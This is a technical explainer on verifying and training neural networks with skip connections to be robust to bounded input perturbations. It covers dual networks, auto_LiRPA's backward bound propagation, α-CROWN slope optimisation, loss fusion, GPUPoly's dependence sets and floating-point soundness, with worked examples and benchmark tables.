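No other layer's values appear in this group, so the verifier can minimise each group separately while z_i keeps the same value everywhere it is used.

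Theorem 1 turns this into a procedure. For each group, the verifier needs a rule for computing ν_i from the prices of later layers, and a number h_i such that the group is never below −h_i. Wong and colleagues call such a pair a dual layer. The prices start at ν_k = −c and pass backwards to ν_1. If each pixel can change by at most ε, the bound is

cᵀz_k ≥ −ν_1ᵀx − ε‖ν_1‖_1 − Σ h_i,

where x is the original image and ‖ν_1‖_1 is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of ν_1. The bound is only as tight as its dual layers.

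### The skip connection in reverse

Suppose layer j feeds an ordinary linear layer, z_{j+1} = W_j z_j + b_j, and a skip connection also carries z_j to an addition at layer i. The group for z_j is

ν_jᵀz_j − ν_{j+1}ᵀ(W_j z_j + b_j) − ν_iᵀz_j = (ν_j − W_jᵀν_{j+1} − ν_i)ᵀz_j − ν_{j+1}ᵀb_j.

Nothing restricts z_j here, so the minimum is minus infinity unless the bracket is zero. The rule for the prices is therefore

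ν_j = W_jᵀν_{j+1} + ν_i.

The first term comes back through the layers of the block. The second comes directly from the addition, so the dual network has a skip connection between the same two layers, in the opposite direction. The dual network adds where the original network copies x into two branches, and copies where the original adds. Gradients in backpropagation follow the same pattern. For a concatenation, the backward step splits the vector of dual variables and returns each piece to its own branch.

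The rule for an addition is exact. Looseness comes from the ReLUs, for which Wong and colleagues use

ν_i = D_i ν_{i+1}.

The matrix D_i multiplies each dual variable by 0 if its ReLU is always off, by 1 if it is always on, and by u/(u − l) if it is unstable. Each unstable ReLU also adds −l·max(0, ν) to h_i, where ν is the dual variable after this multiplication. This is equivalent to enclosing the ReLU between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l), like the parallelogram in DeepZ.

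In the running example, the layers are z_1 = x, z_2 = ReLU(z_1) and z_3 = z_1 − z_2. With l = −1 and u = 1, the slope is 0.5, and the prices are

ν_3 = −c, ν_2 = −ν_3 and ν_1 = 0.5ν_2 + ν_3.

The input interval is centred at 0 and ε is 1, so the lower bound on cy is −|ν_1| − max(0, 0.5ν_2). For c = 1, the dual variables are ν_3 = −1, ν_2 = 1 and ν_1 = −0.5, which gives y ≥ −0.5 − 0.5 = −1. For c = −1, the dual variables change sign and the ReLU term is 0, so −y ≥ −0.5. The bounds on y are therefore −1 and 0.5, the same as with shared zonotope symbols.

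The two branches cancel in the sum 0.5ν_2 + ν_3 before the verifier takes an absolute value. If the verifier took the absolute values 0.5 and 1 separately, it would get the range for independent branches, −2 to 1.5.

The upper bound of 0.5 is looser than necessary. Wong and Kolter's dual problem leaves the slope α of each lower line free, and with α = 1 the running example gives y ≤ x − x = 0, which is exact. Wong and Kolter instead fix α at u/(u − l). The backward pass then multiplies a dual variable by the same number whether it is positive or negative, which makes the whole pass linear.

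### Random projections

Linearity matters because of the computation that training requires. Each bound on a class score or on the input of a ReLU depends on ‖ν_1‖_1 and the sum of the ReLU charges. Computing these exactly requires sending a separate vector through the dual network for each input value and each unstable ReLU. In the worst case, the computation grows with the square of the number of hidden units.

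Wong and colleagues estimate the sums of absolute values with random numbers from the Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails. If C_1, …, C_n are independent standard Cauchy numbers, then a_1C_1 + … + a_nC_n has the same distribution as (|a_1| + … + |a_n|)C, where C is also standard Cauchy. The median of |C| is 1, so if we draw many values of 3C_1 − 4C_2, the median of their absolute values will be close to 7.

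Because the dual network is linear, the program can form r random combinations of the vectors first and send only those through it, instead of thousands of separate vectors. The ReLU terms need one extra vector, since max(0, v) = (|v| + v)/2 and only the absolute values need estimating. For a fixed r, the amount of computation grows in proportion to the size of the network. In a test on a single convolutional layer, the exact method ran out of memory at roughly 50,000 hidden units, while the estimate took 0.96 seconds for 4.2 million.

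Training with projections gave slightly worse results than exact training where Wong and colleagues could measure the difference. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their small network had a verified error of 4.48% at ε = 0.1 after exact training and 4.99% after training with 50 projections.

An estimate can be too low, so it proves nothing about a particular image. After training, the program no longer has to store gradients, so it can compute the bound exactly. For networks too large for exact computation, Wong and colleagues derive a bound that holds with a chosen probability. On an earlier MNIST network, 6,572 estimates would have to hold at once. For 99% confidence that they all do, each would need ten repetitions of 200 projections, and the program would have to increase the largest of the ten results by about 28%.

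### What the residual network gained

Wong and colleagues trained three networks on CIFAR-10. The small one has two convolutional layers and the large one has four, with no skip connections in either. The third has four residual blocks.

| Network | Hidden units | Seconds per epoch | Verified error at 2/255 | Ordinary error at 2/255 | Verified error at 8/255 | Ordinary error at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
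| Small | 6,244 | 48 | 52.75% | 38.91% | 79.25% | 72.24% |
| Large | 62,464 | 466 | 46.59% | 31.28% | 83.43% | 80.56% |
| ResNet | 107,496 | 1,685 | 46.11% | 31.72% | 78.22% | 71.33% |

The best earlier verified error at 2/255 was about 80%, so the training method brought a large improvement, but little of it came from the residual design. At 2/255, the ResNet beat the large network by 0.48 percentage points, or 48 of the 10,000 test images, and did slightly worse on unchanged images. It also had 1.7 times as many hidden units and took 3.6 times as long to train each epoch.

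At 8/255 the ResNet led the large network by 5.21 points, mostly because the large network did badly. The large network misclassified four in five unchanged images and had a higher verified error than the small network, which the ResNet beat by only about one point. These results show that certified training works on a residual network, but they give no strong reason to prefer one.

Mirman and colleagues later trained deeper residual networks, mainly with interval bounds, and found no gain from depth at 8/255. Their 12-layer network reached a verified accuracy of 23.2%, ResNet-18 reached 22.3% and ResNet-34 reached 19.5%, compared with 21.8% for Wong and colleagues' ResNet. Mirman and colleagues suggest that deep residual networks can be trained at all because skip connections provide short paths from input to output. The network could first learn a small robust classifier along these paths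 and then use the other layers where they do little harm.

### Cascades

In certified training, the penalty for poor bounds also pushes weights towards zero, and Wong and colleagues found that many filters ended up unused. They addressed this with a cascade, a sequence of networks in which each one trains only on the images that the earlier ones could not certify. The cascade classifies a new image using the first network that can certify its own answer. With ResNets at 2/255, this lowered the reported verified error from 46.11% to 36.41%, while the error on unchanged images rose from 31.72% to 35.93%. At 8/255, the reported verified error fell from 78.22% to 70.95%.

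The guarantee behind the cascade figures is weaker than the one for single networks. A certificate for the original image shows that one network's answer stays the same under every allowed change, but not that the network can still certify its answer after the change.

With ε = 1, suppose the first network classifies inputs between −1.2 and 1.2 as "cat" and all others as "dog". It can certify "cat" at 0. If an attacker moves the input to 1, the first network still outputs "cat" but cannot certify it, because the inputs within ε now extend to 2. The cascade then uses the second network, and if that network outputs "dog" everywhere, the cascade's answer changes from "cat" to a certified "dog". So 36.41% is not an upper bound on the cascade's error under attack, and the single-network figure of 46.11% is the one to compare with other methods.

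### Certified training since 2018

Training with interval bounds soon overtook training with the dual network. At 8/255, Gowal and colleagues' verified error was about ten percentage points below the ResNet's, which is surprising because interval bounds are much looser. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports two explanations from earlier research: tighter relaxations make the training objective less smooth and harder to optimise, and training with intervals produces networks on which interval bounds are unusually tight.

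Most current methods combine interval bounds with training on attacked images. Melis and colleagues first train a "teacher" network on attacked images, then train a second network to match the teacher's answers while keeping its interval bounds tight. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the second network has a verified accuracy of 65.08% and an ordinary accuracy of 79.21%. At 8/255, the figures are 35.84% and 53.69%. Keeping the bounds tight is essential, because a complete verifier could not prove the teachers robust on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

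Much of the progress at the smaller radius comes from better verifiers. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, evaluate a network trained with MTL-IBP, a method from 2024. Its verified accuracy at 2/255 is 51.35% with a fast incomplete verifier and 63.24% with a complete one. The 2018 ResNet reached 53.89% with its relaxation alone, although its ordinary accuracy was about 12 points lower than the MTL-IBP network's. At 8/255, complete verification adds less than a point to the MTL-IBP network's verified accuracy.

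Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled. After careful tuning, plain interval training reaches 35.35% at 8/255, about half a point below the result of Melis and colleagues. SortNet, which replaces ReLUs with a design that limits the network's sensitivity, reaches 40.39%. Published figures are somewhat too high because researchers commonly tune their settings on the test set. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images, the results were almost always worse.

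The standard network for these comparisons is CNN7, a chain of seven layers with no skip connections. Kaulen and colleagues also tried narrower, wider, shallower and deeper versions, and *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark for certified training, includes a five-layer version. CNN7 has batch normalisation before every ReLU, which rescales the values to centre them near zero. Wong and colleagues found that batch normalisation loosened their bounds, because a ReLU is more likely to be unstable when its input is centred there. With interval training, however, batch normalisation improves the results.

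Residual networks are still used in certified training. For example, *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) includes a ResNet-18 trained for a radius of 8/255 with CROWN-IBP, which combines interval bounds with a backward linear pass. But skip connections are usually added because very deep networks are hard to train, and that reason hardly applies to a network of seven layers. Interval bounds also loosen with depth and at every addition, so researchers have little incentive to build deeper residual networks for this kind of training.

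The triangle relaxation that Wong and Kolter used is still a starting point for verifiers. Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, tighten it with constraints on products of selected pairs of units. This recovers some of the dependencies that a verifier loses when it relaxes each ReLU separately.

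## Linear bounds on any computation graph: auto_LiRPA

Wong and colleagues worked out the backward rule for skip connections by hand. Other groups did the same for recurrent networks, graph networks and transformers, each with its own derivation and its own program. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, compare this to the time before automatic differentiation, when researchers had to derive the gradients of every new network themselves. With their library, auto_LiRPA, the user writes the network as an ordinary program in PyTorch, a deep-learning library, and auto_LiRPA derives the bounds from the computation graph. (LiRPA stands for linear relaxation based perturbation analysis.)

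In 2020, interval bound propagation and ERAN, the program that contains DeepPoly, already accepted general graphs. But interval bounds are loose. ERAN did not provide gradients of its bounds, so nobody could use ERAN's bounds for training. auto_LiRPA computed backward linear bounds on general graphs and provided the gradients of those bounds.

The library is now part of several verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, which Ladner and colleagues list in first place in the 2026 competition. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) begins its tutorial with a residual block that predicts the next state of a system as x + 0.1·N(x), where N is a small ReLU network. The user writes this formula in PyTorch, gives the range of x, and receives bounds on the result. Merges also appear in control problems where every network is a chain. A common proof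 of stability requires V(x) − V(g(x)) to be positive, where g gives the next state and V is a network that measures the distance from the target. Both terms depend on x, so the subtraction is a merge.

### Forward and backward mode

auto_LiRPA bounds a network's output f(x) between two linear functions of the input:

a_1ᵀx + b_1 ≤ f(x) ≤ a_2ᵀx + b_2.

If each pixel of x can differ from its value in the image x_0 by at most ε, the smallest value of a_1ᵀx + b_1 is a_1ᵀx_0 + b_1 − ε‖a_1‖_1, which is a lower bound on f.

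Forward mode computes such a pair of linear functions for every node, starting from the input. At a linear layer, it combines these functions as interval arithmetic combines numbers, using the sign of each weight to choose the upper or lower function. In the running example, ReLU(x) lies between αx and (x + 1)/2, so y = x − ReLU(x) lies between (x − 1)/2 and (1 − α)x. The x terms from the two branches partly cancel because both branches have bounds in terms of the same x.

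Backward mode propagates bounds backward from the output and is usually tighter than forward mode. Xu and colleagues compare the methods on a small chain with two hidden layers. Intervals give an output range of −56 to 32, forward mode gives −56 to 24.3, and backward mode gives −42 to 24.3. Backward mode reused forward mode's ReLU relaxations, so its tighter lower bound did not come from better information about the hidden layers.

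### The backward pass on a graph

The algorithm keeps a matrix A_i for every node i. It has one row for each output of the network and one column for each entry of h_i, the node's own output. There is also a vector d of constants. For the lower bound, the inequality

f(x) ≥ Σ A_i h_i(x) + d

holds at every stage. At the start, the matrix for the output node is the identity and everything else is zero, so the inequality only states that f(x) ≥ f(x). Each step then replaces one term A_i h_i with something no larger, written in terms of node i's predecessors. The upper bound has its own matrices and constants, with the inequalities reversed.

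The replacement depends on the type of node:

- For a linear layer h_i = W h_j + b, the verifier adds A_i W to A_j and A_i b to d.
- For an addition h_i = h_j + h_k, it adds a copy of A_i to both A_j and A_k.
- For a concatenation h_i = [h_j; h_k], it splits A_i by columns. If h_j has two entries, h_k has one and A_i = [2, −1, 3], then A_j receives [2, −1] and A_k receives 3.
- For an unstable ReLU, it looks at the sign of each coefficient. In a lower bound, a positive coefficient takes the lower line αx and a negative one takes the upper line. In an upper bound, the choice is reversed.

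Only the ReLU rule loses precision. Li and colleagues give one exact rule, multiplying A_i by each M in turn, for any node that computes M_1h_1 + … + M_rh_r + c. Addition is the case where every M is the identity matrix. For concatenation, each M places its vector in the right position and fills the rest with zeros.

When several later nodes use the output of node j, the verifier computes the matrix A_j by summing a contribution from each of them. Wong and colleagues' rule for residual networks uses the same sum. In a dense block with five layers, every layer uses the block's input, so the input's matrix includes a contribution from each layer.

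The verifier must not process node j until this sum is complete. Before the backward pass, it therefore walks back through the graph once and counts how many nodes take each node's output directly as input, ignoring those that do not affect the network's output. A queue holds the nodes that are ready, at first just the output node. The verifier takes a node from the queue, applies the rule for its type and lowers the count of each predecessor by one. When a node's count reaches zero, it joins the queue, unless it is an input. When the queue is empty, only the inputs still have nonzero matrices, and these matrices are the coefficients of the final linear bound.

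We can run this on the example by writing it as r = ReLU(x), s = −r and y = x + s. The input x has two successors, the ReLU and the addition.

| Node processed | Upper bound on y | Unprocessed successors of x |
|---|---|---|
| None | y | 2 |
| Addition | x + s | 1 |
| Negation | x − r | 1 |
| ReLU | x − αx = (1 − α)x | 0 |

The coefficient of r is −1, so the upper bound on y uses the lower line of the ReLU. The lower bound on y uses the upper line, which gives y ≥ x − (x + 1)/2 = (x − 1)/2. For x between −1 and 1, y therefore lies between −1 and 1 − α. Setting α to 1 gives the exact range, −1 to 0, and setting α to 0 gives −1 to 1.

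### Waiting for every successor

Suppose two later nodes use r = ReLU(x), again with x between −1 and 1, and the backward pass produces a coefficient of +1 from one and −1 from the other. Their sum is 0, so r disappears from the bound. If the verifier instead relaxed r separately for each coefficient, the upper bound would take the upper line for +1 and the lower line for −1:

r − r ≤ (x + 1)/2 − αx = (0.5 − α)x + 0.5.

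The largest value of the right-hand side is 0.5 + |0.5 − α|, which is at least 0.5 for every α, although r − r is always zero.

Forward mode gives the same loose bound because it replaces r with two lines at the ReLU, before reaching the point where r cancels. Zonotopes avoid this problem because they represent the ReLU's approximation error with a symbol, which cancels along with the other terms.

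In the original residual network design, this situation arises at every block after the first. The block's input x is the output of the previous block's final ReLU, and both F and the skip connection use it. If F subtracts part of x, the verifier can account for the cancellation only by adding the two coefficients of x before relaxing that ReLU.

Processing a node separately for each successor would also be slow. The verifier would follow every path from output to input, and a stack of n residual blocks has 2^n paths, or 1,024 for ten blocks. Processing the node once but too early would be worse, because the bound could be wrong. If the output is r + r and the verifier drops the second coefficient, it reports an upper bound of 1 when the true maximum is 2. Xu and colleagues prove that, with the counter, the algorithm processes every node exactly once, after all the nodes that depend on it,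 and that the final bounds are sound.

*The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes Luna, a C++ program that implements the same kind of analysis and passes constants backwards together with the matrices. At an addition, Luna copies the matrix to both predecessors but passes the constant to only one of them, because otherwise it would count the constant twice when the branches meet again. auto_LiRPA's algorithm avoids this problem by adding all constants to the single vector d.

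These proofs assume exact arithmetic and a program without bugs. Luna, like other leading verifiers, computes with floating-point numbers and does not account for rounding errors. *TorchLean* (2026) offers a check against bugs. An external verifier supplies its bounds as a certificate, and the proof assistant Lean compares them with bounds it computes itself. A bound looser than Lean's passes, but a tighter one fails unless Lean can prove it.

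### Choosing the slopes

CROWN and DeepPoly, developed separately by two groups, are backward methods of this kind, and both choose α by comparing areas. The areas are equal in the running example, so CROWN's rule sets α to 0. This gives a range of −1 to 1, which is looser than the −1 to 0.5 that DeepZ and the dual network give. Those two methods use parallel lines, which here amounts to α = 0.5.

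The area rule fails here because it considers the ReLU alone and ignores how the network uses its output. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, addressed this with α-CROWN, which tunes the slopes by gradient descent. For a lower bound it solves

max over α of (min over x of L(x, α)),

where L is the linear lower bound from the backward pass. For an upper bound, it minimises over α the largest value of the linear upper bound. The inner problem has a simple formula, so the verifier only has to search over α.

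In the running example, the upper bound is 1 − α, so gradient descent increases α. According to its *Bound Options* page, auto_LiRPA uses the Adam optimiser by default, with a step size of 0.5 that shrinks by 2% after each step. Starting from 0, α would move to 0.5, 0.99, and then its limit of 1, where the bound is exact.

The best slope depends on the quantity being bounded. For a lower bound on ReLU(x) itself, the lower line gives −α, so α = 0 is best. Luna therefore keeps separate slopes for upper and lower bounds, and for each layer where a backward pass starts.

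If the bounds on the hidden units are fixed, the best slopes give the same result as a linear program with the triangle relaxation. α-CROWN can give tighter bounds than such a program because its slopes also affect the hidden bounds. For example, the original residual design applies a second ReLU after the addition, so that z = ReLU(y) with y = x − ReLU(x). Here z is always 0. If the verifier first bounds y with α = 0, it gets −1 to 1, and the upper line for the second ReLU is (y + 1)/2. A linear program can then prove that y ≤ 0, but with this line fixed it proves only that z ≤ 0.5. α-CROWN can raise α to 1 in the pass that bounds y, which gives y ≤ 0, so the second ReLU is always off and z = 0.

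*Fast and Complete* reports that this optimisation can run 10 to 100 times faster than solving a linear program, because it runs on a graphics processor. The optimisation cannot remove all the looseness in the bounds, since each ReLU still has only one line bounding it from above and one from below. Complete verifiers use branch and bound to deal with the remaining looseness.

LeCates and Wu tested α-CROWN on networks with residual connections and 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, using 200 problems from the competition's cifar100 benchmark. With 20 optimisation steps on a graphics processor, auto_LiRPA took an average of 25 seconds per problem and Luna took 13, and their output ranges had the same average width. Without a graphics processor and with a limit of 300 seconds per problem, auto_LiRPA finished 100 problems and Luna finished 170.

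On linearizenn, another benchmark that includes residual connections, Luna's ranges averaged 43.4 compared with 48.4, about 10% narrower. LeCates and Wu attribute such differences to their design choices, one of which is that Luna never loosens a hidden bound during the search. Gradient descent could otherwise loosen a hidden bound to improve the output bound slightly, which might make more ReLUs unstable later. Luna's published list of operations includes addition but not concatenation, while auto_LiRPA supports both.

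### Bounds on the hidden units

Running a separate backward pass to bound the input of each ReLU takes far more computation than bounding only the final output. Xu and colleagues therefore also describe a variant that bounds the hidden units with a method that needs less computation, then runs one backward pass from the output.

The table below gives running times for a network with D input values, K outputs and N units that need bounds. Times are in multiples of one ordinary run of the network, ignoring constant factors. The last column uses the ResNet that Wong and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, which has 107,496 hidden units.

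| Hidden units | Output | Time | CIFAR-10 ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Intervals | 1 | 1 |
| Intervals | Backward | K | 10 |
| Forward | Forward | D | 3,072 |
| Forward | Backward | D + K | 3,082 |
| Backward | Backward | N | over 107,000 |

Training usually combines intervals with a backward pass. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) introduced this combination for chains, calling it CROWN-IBP, because training with linear bounds throughout could be hundreds of times slower than ordinary training, while interval training was fast but sometimes unstable. Xu and colleagues extended it to general graphs.

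A verifier that checks a finished network can use more computation. Luna uses interval bounds to find the stable units, then runs backward passes only for the unstable ones. It also skips the backward pass for any layer that depends linearly on the input, because the intervals there are exact. Kouvaros, Brückner and colleagues save time within each pass by checking at every step which ReLUs are stable and using this to simplify the matrix, with no loss of precision.

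Memory use follows a similar pattern. With ten class scores as outputs, the matrix for a layer of 65,536 units has 655,360 entries, compared with 201 million numbers in a zonotope for the same layer. At a skip connection, the verifier needs to keep only this small matrix while it processes F. But a backward pass from one hidden layer of 65,536 units to another of the same size needs a matrix with 4.3 billion entries. For convolutions, most of these entries are zero, and GPUPoly, a verifier for graphics processors, takes advantage of this.

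### Loss fusion

Even the fast combination of intervals and a backward pass needs matrices with K rows, one per class. This is manageable with ten classes, but training becomes about 200 times slower with 200 classes. Xu and colleagues avoid this with loss fusion, which treats the training loss as the last node of the graph and bounds it directly.

Let m_j = f_t(x) − f_j(x) be the margin between the correct class t and class j. The usual training loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, equals log S, where

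S = Σ e^(−m_j),

and the sum includes m_t = 0. Earlier methods computed a lower bound on each margin and inserted these bounds into the formula. Loss fusion replaces each exponential with a straight line above it. The curve bends upwards, so the line through its two end points is a valid upper bound. The sum of these lines is one linear function of all the margins, so the backward pass needs only one row, however many classes there are.

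Fusion can also make the bound tighter, because the sum is another place where dependent quantities meet. Take three classes with margins 0, x and −x, where x lies between −1 and 1. Then S = 1 + e^(−x) + e^x. Bounding the margins separately gives −1 for both x and −x, so S ≤ 1 + e + e, or about 6.44. For v between −1 and 1, the straight line above e^v is approximately 1.175v + 1.543. Adding the lines for v = −x and v = x gives

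S ≤ 1 + 1.175(−x + x) + 3.086 ≈ 4.09,

which is the true maximum.

Xu and colleagues prove that fusion never gives a looser bound on the loss than the older method if both start from the same bounds on the margins. In actual training they start from different bounds, because fusion's lines for the exponentials depend on interval bounds on the margins, while the older method computes tighter linear bounds on those margins. Fusion is therefore guaranteed only to save time and memory, and its bound on the loss may be looser or tighter.

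Without fusion, training a DenseNet with linear bounds ran out of memory on the available hardware, four graphics cards with 44 GB in total. With fusion, it used 27.5 GB on CIFAR-10 with 256 images at a time, compared with 6.6 GB for ordinary training and 16.8 GB for interval training. The fused version took 91 seconds per epoch, about four times as long as ordinary training.

Without fusion, the DenseNet fit in memory on CIFAR-10 only with fewer images at a time, and an epoch took 187 seconds. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, it did not fit even with one image per card. A plain seven-layer chain did fit without fusion, but an epoch took 4,344 seconds, compared with 98 seconds with fusion.

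### Training networks with merges in 2020

Xu and colleagues used loss fusion to train CNN-7, which is a plain chain of layers, and three networks with merges. The DenseNet has three dense blocks. The other two are residual networks: WideResNet, which has few but wide layers, and ResNeXt, whose blocks split into parallel groups of channels. The table gives the verified error in percent, at ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ε = 1/255 for Tiny ImageNet.

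| Network | CIFAR-10, interval training | CIFAR-10, linear bounds | Tiny ImageNet, interval training | Tiny ImageNet, linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 69.56 | 66.62 | 87.96 | 87.31 |
| DenseNet | 69.59 | 67.57 | 86.87 | 85.44 |
| WideResNet | 70.04 | 67.77 | 85.15 | 84.14 |
| ResNeXt | 70.41 | 68.25 | 87.70 | 86.95 |

Training with linear bounds lowered the verified error of every network, by two to three percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by about one on Tiny ImageNet. Adding merges did not help on CIFAR-10, where the chain had the lowest verified error. Its 66.62% was slightly better than the 66.94% of CROWN-IBP, the best earlier result with a similar method.

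On Tiny ImageNet, all three networks with merges beat the chain, WideResNet by 3.17 points. Size may explain much of this. The WideResNet for Tiny ImageNet had layers two and a half times as wide as the one for CIFAR-10, while the hidden layers of CNN-7 stayed the same. WideResNet's ordinary error was also lower than the chain's (72.18% against 78.42%). A larger network helps more when there are 200 classes to tell apart, and the comparison does not separate the effect of size from that of skip connections.

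The choice of verifier may also have affected the order. Xu and colleagues used linear bounds only while they gradually raised ε during training, and reduced the weight of those bounds to zero by the end of that phase. The rest of the training, about half, used interval bounds alone. They then computed all the verified errors in the table with intervals, which lose precision at every merge. A backward verifier might prove more images robust for the DenseNet and the residual networks than these figures suggest, though training with intervals should have reduced the difference.

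The method was also applied to a version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes and images of 64 × 64 pixels. A WideResNet had a verified error of 91.27% at radius 1/255, against the 93.87% Gowal and colleagues reported for interval training at the same radius. The method's results are all from 2020, and the carefully tuned interval training of Kaulen and colleagues has since improved on them on CIFAR-10.

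Xu and colleagues compare the bounds themselves more directly on a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, whose blocks contain residual connections. They trained a small one in the ordinary way to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then allowed up to six words in each review to change to synonyms. Its accuracy on unchanged reviews was 82%. Interval bounds proved the classification correct and robust for 0.6% of the test reviews, compared with 35.0% for forward mode and 38.7% for forward mode followed by a backward pass. Part of the gap arises because the interval method ignores the six-word limit. When only one word could change, the two linear methods reached 60.6% and 65.0%.

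## Residual networks with a million neurons: GPUPoly

A backward verifier gets its tightest bounds by running a separate backward pass for every layer, which can take days on a large residual network. In *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Zhong, Ta and colleagues (2021) ran DeepPoly on a CPU for one CIFAR-10 image, using an 18-layer residual network and ε = 8/255. The run took about 41 hours, and runs at this radius needed up to 20.6 GB of memory. In *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, Müller, Serre and colleagues (2021) introduced GPUPoly, a GPU version of DeepPoly that is just as precise. GPUPoly took a median of 16.9 milliseconds per image on a network of the same design, size and training.

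### The cost of a backward pass for every layer

In a network with n layers of N neurons each, a backward pass that bounds every neuron in one layer needs an N × N matrix of coefficients, with one row per neuron. Moving back one layer means multiplying this matrix by another, which takes about N³ multiplications.

A pass that starts at layer ℓ takes ℓ such steps. Passes from all n layers take 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 steps, so the total computation grows as O(n²N³). Doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples the computation, and doubling their width multiplies it by eight. For layers of 65,536 units, N³ is about 2.8 × 10¹⁴, and 34 layers need 595 steps.

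Most coefficients in a convolutional network are zero, but standard matrix routines still store and multiply the zeros. Müller and colleagues report that verifiers built on such routines ran out of memory on networks with about 170,000 units.

### Dependence sets

GPUPoly avoids the zeros by working out in advance which coefficients can be nonzero. A unit's first dependence set contains the units whose outputs that unit takes directly as input. The second contains the direct inputs of the units in the first, and so on. After m steps of a backward pass from one unit, only the units in its m-th dependence set can have nonzero coefficients.

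In a convolutional network, each dependence set is a rectangular block of pixel positions with all their channels. Suppose the block is W positions wide, and the next convolution on the way back has a kernel of width f and a stride of s, meaning that the kernel moves s pixels at a time. The new width is

(W − 1)s + f.

Müller and colleagues give an example with three layers of two channels each. The first layer has 6 × 6 positions, a 2 × 2 convolution reduces this to 5 × 5, and a 3 × 3 convolution reduces it to 3 × 3, both with stride 1. A backward pass from one unit in the last layer starts with a width of 1, which grows to (1 − 1)·1 + 3 = 3 in the middle layer and (3 − 1)·1 + 2 = 4 in the first. The pass therefore needs coefficients for 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 of the 50 units in the middle layer and 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 of the 72 in the first.

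The saving is larger in a real network, at least near the start of a pass. With 3 × 3 kernels and 64 channels of 32 × 32 positions, the first dependence set has 576 of 65,536 units, less than 1%. The set then grows by two positions in height and width per step. After five steps it contains about 12% of the units, and after 16 it can cover the whole image.

The CPU version of DeepPoly also skips zeros, storing each nonzero coefficient with the index of its unit. GPUs handle such lists poorly because they are built to do the same arithmetic on many neighbouring numbers at once. GPUPoly calculates the position and size of each block from the kernel widths and strides, then stores the block's coefficients as a small dense array.

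### Aligning the two branches of a residual block

A unit at the exit of a residual block takes input from both branches, so its dependence set is the union of the two branches' sets. GPUPoly runs the backward pass through each branch separately, then adds the resulting coefficients unit by unit at the layer where the branches began. auto_LiRPA computes the same sum at a layer with two successors.

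The two sets can differ in size because the branches contain different layers. Suppose F is two 3 × 3 convolutions with stride 1, and the skip connection carries its input unchanged. For one unit at row 10, column 10, the pass through F produces a 5 × 5 block of coefficients covering rows and columns 8 to 12. The pass through the skip connection produces a single coefficient at row 10, column 10. The program has to add this coefficient to the centre of the block, in the correct channel.

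The difference is larger in blocks that halve the resolution. If the first convolution in F has stride 2 and the skip connection contains a 1 × 1 convolution with stride 2, the widths are 7 for F and 1 for the skip connection.

An error in the alignment would make the result meaningless. Suppose F subtracts the value at row 10, column 10, so the coefficients −1 and 1 should cancel. If the program placed the second coefficient one column too far left, it would instead bound the difference between two neighbouring units. Müller and colleagues say that the sets "need to be overlapped correctly" but omit the details for lack of space.

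In the running example, y = x − ReLU(x), both sets contain only x, and adding the two coefficients gives the upper bound (1 − α)x, the same as auto_LiRPA's. The resulting range depends on how DeepPoly chooses α when the two areas are equal. Zhong and colleagues describe a rule that sets α to 1 in this case, which makes the range exact.

### Stopping early at stable ReLUs

Dependence sets shorten each row of the coefficient matrix, and GPUPoly also reduces the number of rows. The relaxation of a stable ReLU is already exact, so tightening the bounds on its input further has no benefit.

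Like Luna, GPUPoly first uses interval bounds to find stable ReLUs, which need no backward pass. For the others, it starts a backward pass and regularly recalculates their bounds, removing a row as soon as its ReLU is shown to be stable. It then uses the improved bounds to update the intervals for later layers. Müller and colleagues state that this gives the same final result as the full DeepPoly analysis.

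A backward pass can stop partway in a residual block of the original design, where a second ReLU follows the addition, so that z = ReLU(y). Suppose x is the output of some earlier layers and has known bounds of −1 and 1. Intervals give −2 to 1 for y, so the second ReLU could be unstable. When the backward pass reaches x, with α = 1, it gives y ≤ 0. The second ReLU therefore always outputs 0, and GPUPoly can drop its row without continuing through the earlier layers.

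The time this saves depends on the network. If few ReLUs are stable, GPUPoly has to complete almost every backward pass, but the extra checks add negligible time.

### Proofs that survive rounding

Computers round the results of most arithmetic operations, and the rounding depends on the precision and the order of operations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which equals 0 in single precision (32 bits per number) and 1 in double precision (64 bits). A verifier that ignores rounding could report a small positive lower bound when the true value is negative.

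GPUPoly stores an interval in place of each coefficient. In every operation, it rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so the interval always contains the exact value. This accounts for rounding in GPUPoly's own arithmetic. The network also rounds when it runs, so GPUPoly widens each term of a sum to the next representable number in both directions. These measures double the memory needed for coefficients and more than double the number of operations.

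*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) measured how many proofs this precaution loses on five fully connected image classifiers. It lost none in double precision, but in single precision GPUPoly's verified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 network fell from 41.26% to 0.02%, and GPUPoly proved almost nothing on three of the other four networks. The verifier's own rounding errors had accumulated over the backward passes.

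Murray then kept the analysis in double precision and accounted only for rounding in the network, using a deliberately lenient estimate. GPUPoly's verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still only 3.00%. The double-precision proofs apply to a network that runs in double precision, but Murray's networks, like many in use, run in single precision. Murray did not test residual networks, but they also require long backward passes in which rounding errors can build up.

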